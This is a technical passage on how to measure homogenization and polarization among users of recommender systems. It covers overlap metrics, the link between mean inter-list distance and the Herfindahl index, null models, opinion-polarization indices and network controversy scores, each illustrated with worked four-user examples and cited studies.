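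Two users can have the same preference vector without having an item in common. On the four-user service, one user might get N1 and S1 while another gets N2 and S2. They are entirely different if we compare items but identical if we compare categories, since each gets one news story and one sports clip. Comparing items is better if the worry is that people no longer have the same story to talk about, and comparing categories is better if it is that everyone ends up with news and sport.

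### The average over all pairs

If two users' recommendation lists of length L share q items, their inter-list distance is 1 − q/L, where q/L is the fraction of items they share. The mean inter-list distance averages this over all pairs of users. Zhou and colleagues introduced the metric in 2010 as "personalization", but Ferrari Dacrema avoids that name because random recommendations can maximize the metric.

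The Hamming distance, another common choice, counts the catalogue items that appear in exactly one of the two lists. For lists of equal length it is 2(L − q), which is the inter-list distance multiplied by 2L, so the two measures always rank systems in the same order. (Ferrari Dacrema writes it as the catalogue size minus q, which is not the usual definition, but the argument works with either version.)

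Computing the mean by comparing every pair of users is slow, because a million users make about 500 billion pairs. Ferrari Dacrema showed that the mean depends only on how often each item appears, so these comparisons are unnecessary.

Let item i appear in $r_i$ of the n lists. Every two users who both receive the item share it, and $r_i$ users make $r_i(r_i-1)/2$ pairs. Adding this up over all items gives the total number of shared items across all pairs of users:

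$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} q = \sum_i \frac{r_i(r_i-1)}{2}$$

The n lists contain nL recommendations in total, so the $r_i$ add up to nL. An item's share of all recommendations is $r_i/(nL)$, so the squares $r_i^2$ add up to $n^2L^2 \cdot HHI$, where HHI is the Herfindahl index. Dividing the total by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, and by L gives the mean shared fraction:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{n^2L^2 \cdot HHI - nL}{n(n-1)L} = \frac{nL \cdot HHI - 1}{n-1}$$

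The mean inter-list distance is 1 minus this:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(1 - L \cdot HHI)$$

In the four cases, n is 4 and L is 2. Case A has a Herfindahl index of 0.125, so the distance is 4/3 × 0.75 = 1. Case B has an index of 0.5 and a distance of 0. Cases C and D both have an index of 0.25, so their distance is 2/3. Counting pairs gives the same answer. In Case C, four of the six pairs have nothing in common and two are identical. In Case D, two pairs have nothing in common and four share half their items. The average distance is 2/3 in both cases.

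For lists of equal length, then, the mean inter-list distance is the Herfindahl index on another scale. It has the same value for two camps, a ring, or any other arrangement with the same item counts. A platform can also raise it without using any information about its users, by showing popular items less often. Ferrari Dacrema uses this to explain why a re-ranking method that divides each item's score by its popularity made lists more different from one another in earlier experiments.

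A study that reports increases in both concentration and average similarity may therefore be reporting nearly the same fact twice. In their simulations with retail and music data, Barlacchi and colleagues found that average user similarity rose for the same recommenders that raised the collective Gini coefficient. The formula leads us to expect this, although the match is not exact because purchase histories differ in length and the Gini coefficient is not the Herfindahl index.

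Two lists of L items drawn at random from a catalogue of M items share a fraction L/M on average, which gives a baseline for comparison. For the four-user service this is 2/8, or 0.25, so the shared fraction of 0.33 in Cases C and D is only a little above chance, and the fraction of 0 in Case A is below it.

### Why the Jaccard index behaves differently

If two lists of equal length share a fraction s of their items, their Jaccard index is s/(2 − s). Lists that share half their items have an index of 1/3, and identical lists have an index of 1. The Jaccard index therefore gives partial overlap less weight than the shared fraction does, which is why its mean is 0.33 for the camps and 0.22 for the ring.

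The mean Jaccard index does not satisfy the identity exactly, but it lies between $\bar{s}/(2-\bar{s})$ and $\bar{s}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the mean shared fraction. For Cases C and D, that range is 0.20 to 0.33. Case C is at the top because every pair there shares either everything or nothing.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate shoppers. At each of 15 steps, a recommender showed every shopper five products, the shopper picked one, and the recommender retrained on the choices. They compared two traditional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, which score each product separately, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec, which produce a product's code piece by piece, much as a language model produces text.

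For 4,905 shoppers and 2,420 office products, the mean Jaccard index over all pairs of shoppers at the last step was 0.223 for SASRec, 0.138 for Mamba4Rec, 0.108 for TIGER and 0.064 for OneRec. By the limits above, two random SASRec shoppers had on average between 1.1 and 1.8 of their five products in common, which is more overlap than an index of 0.223 may suggest. The effective number of products, 1 divided by the Herfindahl index, was therefore only between 14 and 22 for SASRec, compared with between 42 and 78 for OneRec.

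Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders homogenize users less, and their results on office products support this. Their results on toys and games are more mixed. TIGER finished lowest, at 0.014, but OneRec peaked at 0.103 at the fourth step and finished highest, at 0.057, compared with 0.050 for SASRec.

### Pairs of similar users and pairs of linked users

An average over all pairs mostly compares strangers, because in a large population almost any two users are strangers. To detect groups, an analyst can compare each user only with the users most like them. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) defines top-k similarity this way. If $u_i$ is the preference vector of user i, scaled to length 1, and $N_i^k$ is the set of the k users most similar to user i, then

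$$TS@k = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in N_i^k} u_i \cdot u_j$$

The product $u_i \cdot u_j$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors with nothing in common. If the vectors simply mark which items are in each list, and the lists are equally long, the cosine similarity is the shared fraction q/L. The measure then needs only the lists in the four cases:

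| Case | Mean inter-list distance, all pairs | Top-1 similarity | Top-2 similarity | Top-3 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate interests | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: same hits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: two camps | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| D: ring of overlaps | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With k = 1, the measure distinguishes the camps from the ring, because each user in Case C has an exact double, while in Case D the closest user shares one item of two. With k = 2, the difference disappears, because the second-closest user in Case C belongs to the other camp. With k = 3, the measure covers all pairs and gives the same information as the Herfindahl index. Analysts should keep k below the group size they expect, or report several values of k if they don't know what size to expect.

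Top-1 similarity alone does not distinguish Case B from Case C, since every user has a double in both. It should be reported with the average similarity over all pairs, which is 0 for B and 0.67 for C.

Top-k similarity can also be so close to its maximum that it barely changes. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* measured it over the 300 most similar of 7,375 users on one dataset and got 0.96. A remedy that increased the distance between socially linked users by 8% changed top-k similarity by only 0.4%.

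That distance between linked users is neighbour distance. Where E is the set of social links,

$$ND = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j) \in E} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert$$

For vectors of length 1 with no negative entries, each distance runs from 0 for identical tastes to √2, about 1.41, for tastes with nothing in common. Neighbour distance depends on the links as well as the tastes. If the users in Case C are linked within their camps, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the neighbour distance is 0. If 1 is linked with 3 and 2 with 4, it is 1.41, even though everyone gets the same items. It can also fall without any change in tastes if people drop contacts they disagree with. To measure change in tastes, an analyst should keep the initial links fixed.

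In simulations, neighbour distance often falls while top-k similarity rises, and both changes indicate local convergence. Neither measure shows how far apart the resulting groups are.

### A finding that depended on the choice of pairs

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, asked whether the feedback loop makes users more alike than their tastes justify. They simulated 100 users with fixed preferences and added ten new items at each step. Each user consumed one item per step, chosen based on their imperfect knowledge of what they would like and on how high the recommender ranked each item.

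They compared several recommenders, including popularity ranking, content filtering (based on item descriptions), social filtering (based on what a user's contacts consume), and matrix factorization (which learns hidden dimensions of taste from everyone's behaviour). They also included a random recommender and an ideal one that knows exactly how much each user would enjoy each item.

Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user whom the recommender rated as most similar and computed the Jaccard index of their two histories. They then subtracted a baseline, the same pair's Jaccard index under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes would consume some of the same items even if recommendations were perfect.

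When recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, then drifted back. When the recommenders retrained at every step, all except the random one made users more alike than ideal recommendations did, and the gap grew over time. Users who got less out of the system than they would have under ideal recommendations also tended to be more like their nearest neighbour.

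Chaney and colleagues repeated the comparison with random pairs. All the recommenders except the random one again exceeded the ideal, popularity by the most and content filtering by the least. Each simulated user consumes one new item per step, so all histories are equally long and the identity above applies. The random pairs therefore mostly measured how concentrated consumption was on a few items, so it is unsurprising that the popularity recommender had the highest result.

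In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) describe trying to reproduce the result. They first assumed that the pairs should be users with similar true preferences, which are known in the simulation and never change. Chaney and colleagues had instead used the recommender's estimates of preferences, a difference of one line among hundreds in the program. These estimates change at each retraining and differ between recommenders.

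When users were paired by their true preferences, matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized them less than the ideal recommender did. When users were paired by the recommender's estimate of their preferences, all the recommenders homogenized them more than the ideal one did. Winecoff and colleagues averaged the results over 400 runs, so chance does not explain the reversal.

For example, suppose users 1 and 2 have the same tastes, as do users 3 and 4, so the ideal recommender produces Case C. The actual recommender mistakenly treats users 1 and 3 as alike, and users 2 and 4 as alike, so it gives N1 and S1 to the first pair and M1 and F1 to the second.

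| Pairs compared | Shared fraction, actual recommender | Shared fraction, ideal recommender | Apparent homogenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users the recommender treats as alike (1–3, 2–4) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Users whose tastes really match (1–2, 3–4) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All six pairs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The same eight recommendations can show extreme homogenization, the extreme opposite, or no change, depending on which pairs of users are compared. A recommender gives similar items to people it has classed as similar, so pairs chosen by its own classification are likely to have high overlap.

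Winecoff and colleagues call both definitions reasonable. Pairing users by the recommender's estimate measures how strongly the system homogenizes the users it has grouped together. Pairing them by true preferences measures whether people who would naturally consume the same things still do. A low value on this second measure may just mean that the recommender is bad at finding what they like, so it isn't necessarily a sign of less homogenization.

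Nobody knows users' true preferences on a real platform. Researchers can instead choose the pairs from data collected before the recommender could have influenced users, such as earlier consumption or a survey, and use the same pairs for every system they compare.

Winecoff and colleagues also found that some studies use "homogenization" when comparing only one user's own choices. In a simulation by Aridor and colleagues, for instance, the word mainly refers to the distance between the items that one person chooses at consecutive steps, which is closer to individual diversity. Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations could keep a person's choices from narrowing in this way, but that they also increased overlap between users, as Chaney and colleagues had found. The two teams seemed to disagree largely because they had measured different things.

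### When users grow alike without sharing items

Overlap measures miss any convergence between users that comes from the items themselves becoming more alike. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), which presents a software package for simulating recommenders, gives an example. User A follows only creator C, and user B follows only creator D. C and D make very different things at first, but both respond to their audiences and their work becomes more similar. A and B now consume similar content, but they still have no items in common, so their Jaccard index stays at 0.

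Lucherini and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, the average distance between pairs of users, where each user is represented by the average attributes of everything they have consumed. If content runs along a scale from 0 to 1, and creator C moves from 0.1 to 0.4 while D moves from 0.9 to 0.6, the distance between A's and B's latest items falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

The measure is a distance, so a fall means that users have become more alike. Lucherini and colleagues report that in their simulation with adaptive creators, the distance rose above its level under ideal recommendations for every other recommender, and they interpret the rise as homogenization. Taken at face value, a rise means that users have become less alike, so the simulation is not good evidence that they converged. The example of the drifting creators still holds.

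In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) run a simulation in which each item's genre is a number. They define inter-user diversity as the variance of users' average genres, and intra-user diversity as the variance of genres within one user's consumption, averaged over users. They argue that earlier studies of overlap did not separate these two kinds of diversity.

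One reader might read articles between 0.2 and 0.4 on a political scale and another between 0.6 and 0.8, so they have no articles in common. If their ranges widen to 0–0.6 and 0.4–1, they start to read some of the same articles, but their averages stay at 0.3 and 0.7. An overlap measure would show growing similarity, while inter-user diversity would stay the same and intra-user diversity would rise. The opposite can also happen, with averages moving closer together while each reader's range stays narrow. In the simulation by Anwar and colleagues, recommendations based on past consumption mainly had this effect, lowering inter-user diversity without much change in intra-user diversity.

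Comparing users' averages can also mislead. A reader who consumes equal numbers of items at 0 and 1 has the same average as one who consumes only items at 0.5, so the distance between their averages is 0 even though they have no items in common. Reporting both overlap and the distance between averages avoids both errors.

### Volume and popularity

The Jaccard index depends strongly on differences in the length of users' consumption histories. If one person has played 10 songs and another has played those 10 and 90 more, the index is 10/100, or 0.1, the highest possible value for histories of these lengths. The cosine similarity of the two histories is 10/√(10 × 100), or 0.32, and dividing the number of shared songs by the length of the shorter history gives 1. When users consume very different amounts, a low Jaccard index may therefore reflect only that difference.

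The Jaccard index also depends on how much people consume, even when everyone consumes the same amount. Suppose people pick films at random from a catalogue of 100. If each watches 10, two people share about one film out of 19 distinct ones, for an index of about 0.05. If each watches 20, they share about four out of 36, for an index of about 0.11. The index doubles although people still choose at random. A recommender that leads people to watch more can therefore appear to homogenize users when it has only increased how much they watch.

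Differences in activity can create association even when users have no tastes. Favier, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Do Similarity Measures Measure Similarity?*, call this phantom correlation and illustrate it with a service that has 100 equally popular films. Half the users are casual viewers, who watch any given film with probability 0.01, and the rest are binge watchers, who do so with probability 0.20. Everyone chooses each film independently.

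On average, a film reaches 10.5% of users. If seeing one film were unrelated to seeing another, 0.105², or 1.10%, of users would have seen both. The actual proportion is the average of 0.01² and 0.20², which is 2.0%. The ratio of the actual proportion to the expected one, which researchers call lift, is 1.82. Every pair of films looks related because anyone who has seen one film is probably a binge watcher, and so is more likely than the average user to have seen the other.

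Favier and colleagues then fitted four public datasets with a model in which users differ only in activity. They calculated how much of the association between items the model accounted for, beyond what item popularity and counting noise explain. The share was 81% for a smaller set of MovieLens film ratings, 73% for a larger one and 50% for Amazon books. It was 0 for a Last.fm dataset that lists only each listener's top 50 artists, because nearly all the histories are equally long. Activity explained the general level of association better than it explained which pairs stood out. Across pairs of films in the smaller MovieLens set, the correlation between predicted and observed lift was only 0.31.

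This research concerns the similarity of items, and applying it to the similarity of users is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same when users and items swap roles. Suppose every user has a 0.20 probability of watching each of 50 hits and a 0.01 probability of watching each of 50 obscure films. Two users then share about 2.0 films on average. If all 100 films were equally popular and the users watched just as much, they would share 1.1. The ratio is again 1.82, although these users have no individual tastes.

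One response is to make an item count less toward the similarity of two users the more users have it, as *Hybrid recommendation methods in complex networks* (2014) suggests. A shared obscure film then counts for more than a shared blockbuster. This suits a recommender looking for people with similar tastes, but it is a drawback when measuring homogenization, because users consuming the same blockbusters is part of what critics worry about.

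### Separating volume from taste

Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014), in *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, tried to separate the two effects in real data. They studied an add-on for Apple's iTunes that suggested songs based on the artist currently playing. When users registered, the add-on copied their music library's history, so the researchers could see what each user had added before receiving any recommendations.

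The treated group was 858 people who registered in March 2007. The control group was 858 people who registered later, and whose histories covered the same months, before they had the add-on. The researchers matched the groups on library size and downloading habits. They then counted the songs each person had added from each artist, and used these counts to compute the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of people within a group.

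| | January–February | March–April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, treated | 0.9903 | 0.9842 | −0.0061 |
| Average distance, control | 0.9919 | 0.9910 | −0.0009 |
| Songs added, treated | 97,226 | 173,088 | +78% |
| Songs added, control | 106,431 | 97,553 | −8% |

The treated group moved closer together by 0.0052 more than the control group. The difference is small because, with tens of thousands of artists, almost any two people have almost nothing in common. The treated group's similarity rose from 0.0097 to 0.0158, or about 60%. By a cruder but clearer measure, the proportion of treated pairs with at least one artist in common rose from 24% to 46%, while in the control group it stayed at about 20%.

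Treated users had also added far more songs. To remove this effect, Hosanagar and colleagues randomly sampled as many songs from the later period as there were in the earlier one, repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the results. The extra reduction in distance shrank from 0.0052 to 0.0023, so about 44% of the effect came from a change in the mix of artists and the remaining 56% from people adding more music. When they instead measured the total distance from the typical user to all other users, the change in mix accounted for about 55%.

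This correction equalizes each group's total but not the amount each person consumed, so individual differences in activity could still affect the result. It also assumes that purchases are independent, which is doubtful for people who buy whole albums.

The researchers also checked whether users had split into separate groups, which an average distance could conceal. They sorted users into five clusters by their earlier music and tracked the distances between users within and across clusters. After the correction for volume, the distance between users from different clusters fell by 0.0029 more in the treated group than in the control group. The change in distance within clusters did not differ significantly between the two groups. Users with similar tastes had become more alike only because they consumed more, while users with different tastes had also moved towards the same artists.

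Inside the clusters, raw distances rose in both groups, from 0.9785 to 0.9809 for treated users and from 0.9793 to 0.9875 for the control group, because some people were in the same cluster by chance and their later choices looked less alike. The same drift affects any study that picks the most similar pairs at the start and then follows them. Without the control group, Hosanagar and colleagues would have concluded that the recommendations were driving similar users apart.

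In this study, users became more alike while consumption became less concentrated. The Gini coefficient over artists fell from 0.906 to 0.877 in the treated group and hardly changed in the control group. This doesn't contradict the identity that ties average overlap to the Herfindahl index, because that identity holds for lists of equal length. Together, these findings suggest that users were discovering artists that other users already had, rather than all converging on a few stars.

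The study's main weakness is that people chose to register, and matching can only correct for differences the researchers could measure. It also covers one music service in 2007, whose suggestions relied mostly on the content of the music. Simulations suggest that the type of recommender strongly affects how alike users become. In Barlacchi and colleagues' earlier simulation with Amazon data, two recommenders strongly increased average user similarity as more shoppers followed recommendations, and another reduced it by up to 33%.

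### Comparing with a null model

A null model generates artificial data that keeps some features of the real data and randomizes the rest. For overlap between users, the useful features to keep are the number of items each user has and the number of users each item has. The analyst can then see how much similarity these numbers produce without any shared taste.

Swap randomization does this in small steps. The program picks two users and two items such that, of the two items, the first user has only the first and the second user has only the second. It then exchanges the items. Each user still has as many items as before, and each item still has as many users. After a very large number of exchanges, the table is effectively random, and the analyst computes the similarity measure on it. Repeating the whole process, say, 1,000 times gives a range of values to compare with the value from the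 real data. Another method, the bipartite configuration model, calculates a probability for each pair of user and item so that the totals match the real ones on average.

In Case C, a single exchange can turn the two groups into a ring. If user 2 gives N1 to user 3 and receives M1, the four lists become N1 and S1, S1 and M1, N1 and F1, and M1 and F1. Each user now shares one item with each of two others.

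There are 90 ways to distribute the four items of Case C so that each user has two items and each item has two users. Of these, 18 are pairs of camps and 72 are rings. Top-1 similarity is 1 for the camps and 0.5 for the rings, so its average under the null model is 0.6. Case C scores 1, which is above that average, but one in five random arrangements also scores 1, so four users are too few to show that the camps reflect taste.

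The mean inter-list distance is 2/3 in all 90 arrangements, as the identity implies. Comparing it with this null model would therefore never show an effect, whatever the population size. A null model that preserves item popularity can test only measures that depend on which users share items, such as top-k similarity.

A null model that preserves item popularity can also hide the homogenization the analyst set out to find. In Case B all four users have the same two items, and no other arrangement has the same totals. The real value therefore equals the null value, and the most homogenized of the four cases shows no excess similarity. If the recommender made a few items popular, a null model that keeps their popularity includes that effect in the baseline. An analyst who wants to know whether everyone is getting the same hits should compare the lists with random ones drawn evenly from the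 catalogue, with lists from before the recommender was introduced, or with those of a control group. The popularity-preserving model suits the narrower question of whether particular users are more alike than item popularity alone would make them.

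## Measuring polarization

Most people would call only Case C polarized. Top-1 similarity captures the agreement within Case C's two camps but not the distance between them. A measure of polarization has to capture both, and the formulas researchers use to do this often give conflicting results.

### Several properties under one name

In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) review how researchers model and measure changes in opinion. They find broad agreement that, on a scale with two ends, polarization is highest when half the population is at each end and lowest when everyone holds the same opinion, even an extreme one. Researchers don't agree on how to rank the cases in between, because "polarization" covers several properties that can change separately: how widely opinions are spread, how far apart the groups are, how closely each group's members agree, and whether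 the groups are equal in size. Bramson and colleagues, whom the review cites, count nine aspects of polarization.

The most common measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean opinion:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and dividing it by half the length of the scale gives a normalized version with a maximum of 1. The normalized mean difference is the average distance on the scale between two people drawn at random, also divided by half the length of the scale.

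Two other measures are designed to detect groups. The index in *Measuring Political Polarization* (2015), a study of Venezuelan Twitter, splits people at the neutral point. It multiplies the distance between the two sides' average positions, as a fraction of the scale, by 1 minus the difference between the sides' shares of the population. The bimodality coefficient is $(\gamma^2+1)/\kappa$, where γ is the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and κ is the kurtosis (how much of the variation comes from a few distant values).

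The table applies all four to invented populations on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Population | Normalized standard deviation | Normalized mean difference | Venezuela index | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% at −1, 10% at 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Half at −0.5, half at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Even spread from −1 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
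| Everyone at 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The standard deviation and the mean difference are higher for opinions spread evenly across the scale than for two tight groups, each halfway between the center and an extreme, because they measure only spread. The Venezuela index is the same for both populations because it does not measure how closely people on each side agree. The bimodality coefficient distinguishes them, but it equals 1, its maximum, for every population that holds exactly two positions, even if 99 people are at 0.01 and one is at 0.02.

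*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current measures, gives 0.55 as the usual threshold for the bimodality coefficient. A uniform distribution scores 5/9, or about 0.556, which is roughly at the threshold, and according to the survey, a distribution that is skewed but not bimodal can also exceed it.

Musco, Ugander and colleagues (2021), in *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, argue for measuring how opinions cluster instead of how far they spread. They compare six opinions spaced evenly from −1 to 1 with three at −0.5 and three at 0.5. The even spacing has the higher variance (2.8 against 1.5), but the two camps have the higher bimodality coefficient (1 against 0.58). They also cite evidence that people perceive polarization when they see distinct groups, not when the absolute differences are large. Their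 definition requires a score to stay the same when every opinion is multiplied by a constant, so two camps that nearly agree score as high as two camps at opposite extremes.

The variances in that example are sums over the six people, not averages. *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement* (Li and Zhao, 2021) also defines polarization as a sum. A sum doubles when the population doubles, so an analyst has to divide by the number of people before comparing two platforms.

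Some authors measure polarization as distance from neutrality instead of distance from the mean. *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (2022) lists both among the most popular definitions. If everyone's opinion moves from 0 (neutral) to 0.9, the variance stays at 0, but the average squared distance from neutrality rises from 0 to 0.81. Polarization measured from neutrality can therefore increase even when everyone agrees completely.

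### Groups and their sizes

In 1994 the economists Esteban and Ray proposed a formula that distinguishes polarization from inequality. Starnini and colleagues give it in this form, where $p_i$ is the share of people who hold opinion $x_i$ and R is the length of the scale:

$$\text{Pol}_\alpha = \frac{2^{1+\alpha}}{R}\sum_{i,j} p_i^{1+\alpha}\, p_j\, |x_i - x_j|$$

With α = 0, this is the normalized mean difference. With a higher α, large groups count for more than their share of the population. Two equal groups at the ends of the scale score 1 for any α. Four equal groups at evenly spaced positions score 0.83 with α = 0 and 0.42 with α = 1, so a reader needs to know α to interpret the score.

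In the formula, people form a group only if they hold exactly the same opinion, so when α is above 0, the score depends on how finely the survey question divides the scale. With α = 1, evenly spread answers score 0.59 on a three-point question and 0.13 on an eleven-point question.

If the groups are known in advance, for example from party membership, an analyst can split the variance into a part between groups and a part within them. With $w_g$ as group g's share of the population and $\bar{x}_g$ as its mean opinion,

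$$\text{Var} = \sum_g w_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^2 + \sum_g w_g \text{Var}_g$$

Suppose four people hold the opinions 0, 0, 1 and 1, which have a variance of 0.25. If the two people at 0 belong to one party and the two at 1 to another, opinion is divided along party lines and all the variance is between the parties. If each party has one member at 0 and one at 1, the total variance is the same, but all of it is within the parties.

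When polarization is measured as the share of opinion variance that lies between groups, the group labels must not come from the opinions themselves. If opinions are spread evenly and people are split at the midpoint into "left" and "right", 75% of the variance lies between the groups, although the population has no camps. The share also doesn't show how far apart the groups are: if everyone in one group is at 0.49 and everyone in the other is at 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, it is 100%.

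### The variance of pairwise distances

Recommender data seldom come with a single opinion scale or with party labels. They do allow an analyst to compute a distance $d_{ij}$ between any two users, from their lists or their preference vectors. In a population with two camps, any two users are either very close or far apart, so the distances vary a lot. The variance of pairwise distances, which Starnini and colleagues trace to work by Flache and Macy in 2011, uses this:

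$$PDV = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar{d})^2$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean distance over all pairs. With the inter-list distance, the four cases give:

| Case | Distances of the six pairs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate interests | six of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: same hits | six of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: two camps | two of 0, four of 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| D: ring of overlaps | four of 0.5, two of 1 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

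The variance distinguishes the camps from the ring, but it is 0 in both A and B, the two most different of the four cases. A variance near 0 means only that all pairs are about equally far apart, so an analyst should always report the mean distance with it.

The same arithmetic applies to surveys. Suppose four people each answer two yes-or-no questions. If two say no to both and two say yes to both, the distances match Case C. If the four give all four possible combinations of answers, the distances match Case D. Each question splits both groups in half, but we can predict one answer from the other only in the first group. Political scientists call this property "constraint" or "issue alignment". Computing the variance of one question at a time cannot detect it.

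For large camps of equal size, with identical members and the same distance d between any two camps, the value depends on the number of camps K. A fraction 1/K of all pairs are in the same camp and have a distance of 0, and the rest have a distance of d, so

$$PDV = d^2\,\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

This is d²/4 for two camps, 3d²/16 for four and 0.09d² for ten. (Case C has 0.22 instead of 0.25 because, with only four users, a third of the pairs are in the same camp instead of half.) The polarization score therefore falls as a population splits into more isolated camps. This makes the measure suitable for studying whether a society is splitting in two, but not whether it is fragmenting.

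In the simulation in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, the variance of pairwise distances between users fell as the number of item categories rose from 5 to 14, and the paper concludes that more categories reduce polarization. But the variance would also fall, from 0.16d² to 0.07d², if every user were devoted to a single category, with users split evenly among the categories and any two groups a distance d apart. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that groups moved closer together.

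The measure can also reach its maximum without opposing camps. Suppose about 71% of users receive identical lists and each of the others receives a list that overlaps with nobody else's. Half of all pairs then have a distance of 0 and half have a distance of d, which gives d²/4, the same as two equal camps. But this population has a mainstream and a fringe of people with unusual tastes. Counting the clusters or plotting the distances would distinguish the two cases.

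The number of topics also affects measured polarization. *Paths to Polarization* (2018) proves that if people hold extreme positions on each of K issues, assigned at random, the variance of pairwise distances falls in proportion to 1/K. Two such people disagree on about half of the issues, and with more issues, fewer pairs are far from half. A survey with ten questions will therefore tend to show less polarization by this measure than one with two, even if everyone is equally extreme on every question.

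### Disagreement and neighbour correlation

None of these formulas uses information about who is in contact with whom. Disagreement does. Li and Zhao define it as the sum over all social links of the squared difference in opinion, multiplied by the strength of the link:

$$D = \sum_{(i,j)\in E} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2$$

Neighbour correlation is the correlation, across users, between a user's opinion and the average opinion of the people they are linked to. Starnini and colleagues use a high value as the formal sign of an echo chamber. The measure distinguishes networks where like-minded people cluster together from networks whose clusters are unrelated to opinion.

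In the table, four users have two links of strength 1.

| Opinions of users 1 to 4 | Links | Variance | Disagreement | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1–2, 3–4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1–3, 2–4 | 0.25 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1–2, 3–4 | 0.0025 | 0 | 1 |

Disagreement is 0 when two opposing camps each agree internally and have no links to each other, so a low value indicates low polarization only if the variance of opinions is also low. Neighbour correlation is 1 both for opposite camps and for camps that barely differ. In models of opinion change, disagreement can rise while variance falls, or the reverse.

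Some studies add polarization and disagreement to get a polarization-disagreement index. With the summed form of polarization that Li and Zhao use, the index is 1 for the first row and 3 for the second, although the users' opinions are the same in both. The index is higher (worse) where people talk to those who disagree with them, so it is unsuitable for researchers who regard such contact as healthy.

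The names of the measures are also unreliable. The survey by Wang and colleagues defines "polarization" as the distance between the beliefs of linked users, which others would call disagreement. The survey describes the formula as an average over connected users, but it divides by the square of the number of users. If everyone has ten links and the typical distance is 1, the score is 0.01 for a network of 1,000 users and 0.00001 for a network of a million. The survey also requires the network to break into separate communities, but few links cross between communities in such a network, which lowers the score.

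### How hard it is to cross the network

Analysts often know who reposts whom but not what users think. *Quantifying Controversy in Social Media* (2015) presents random-walk controversy, a measure that uses only the links between users. The analyst builds a network of the people who discuss a topic, divides it into two sides, X and Y, and marks the few users with the most links on each side. A program then picks either side with equal probability, starts at a random user there, and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour until it reaches a marked user on either side.

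Let $P_{AB}$ be the share of the walks ending on side B that started on side A. Then

$$RWC = P_{XX}P_{YY} - P_{XY}P_{YX}$$

If 90% of the walks that end on each side started there, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.80. If half did, the score is 0. A higher score means an ordinary user on one side is less likely to encounter a prominent user on the other.

A polarization score based only on links between users does not measure their opinions. Two singers' fan groups that never repost each other would score as high as supporters of two hostile parties. The links must also represent approval, because counting angry replies as links would connect opposing camps.

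Simpler scores count links. One version of the E-I index is the share of links within groups minus the share between them, so a high value means separation. Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so −1 means complete separation. Modularity compares the number of links within groups with the number expected if each person kept the same number of links but connected at random.

### High scores from random networks

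*Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) tested eight network scores, including these three, on random networks with no camps. All eight were high when the networks resembled real ones in size and in how links were distributed. One reason is that, before computing the score, the analyst usually runs an algorithm that looks for two groups with as few links between them as possible, and it will find two groups in any network. In a sparse network, chance alone leaves gaps that make the groups look separate.

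A network without camps can still have a high random-walk controversy score, because a few users with very many links can trap a random walk on the side where it started. Salloum and colleagues shuffled the links of two Twitter networks at random, keeping each user's number of links. The network around a British election debate scored 0.57, and its shuffled versions averaged 0.27. The network around a Finnish debate on a transgender law scored 0.68, and its shuffled versions averaged 0.74.

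Their remedy is to subtract the score that the shuffled networks produce. For a network G and a score Φ,

$$\hat{\Phi}(G) = \Phi(G) - \langle \Phi(G_{CM}) \rangle$$

where $\langle \Phi(G_{CM}) \rangle$ is the average over shuffled versions. Salloum and colleagues used 500 shuffles per network, and ran the grouping algorithm again on each one. A variant also divides the result by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. The correction reverses the order of the two Twitter networks. The election debate scores 0.30 and the transgender-law debate scores −0.06, which means it is no more divided than chance would make it.

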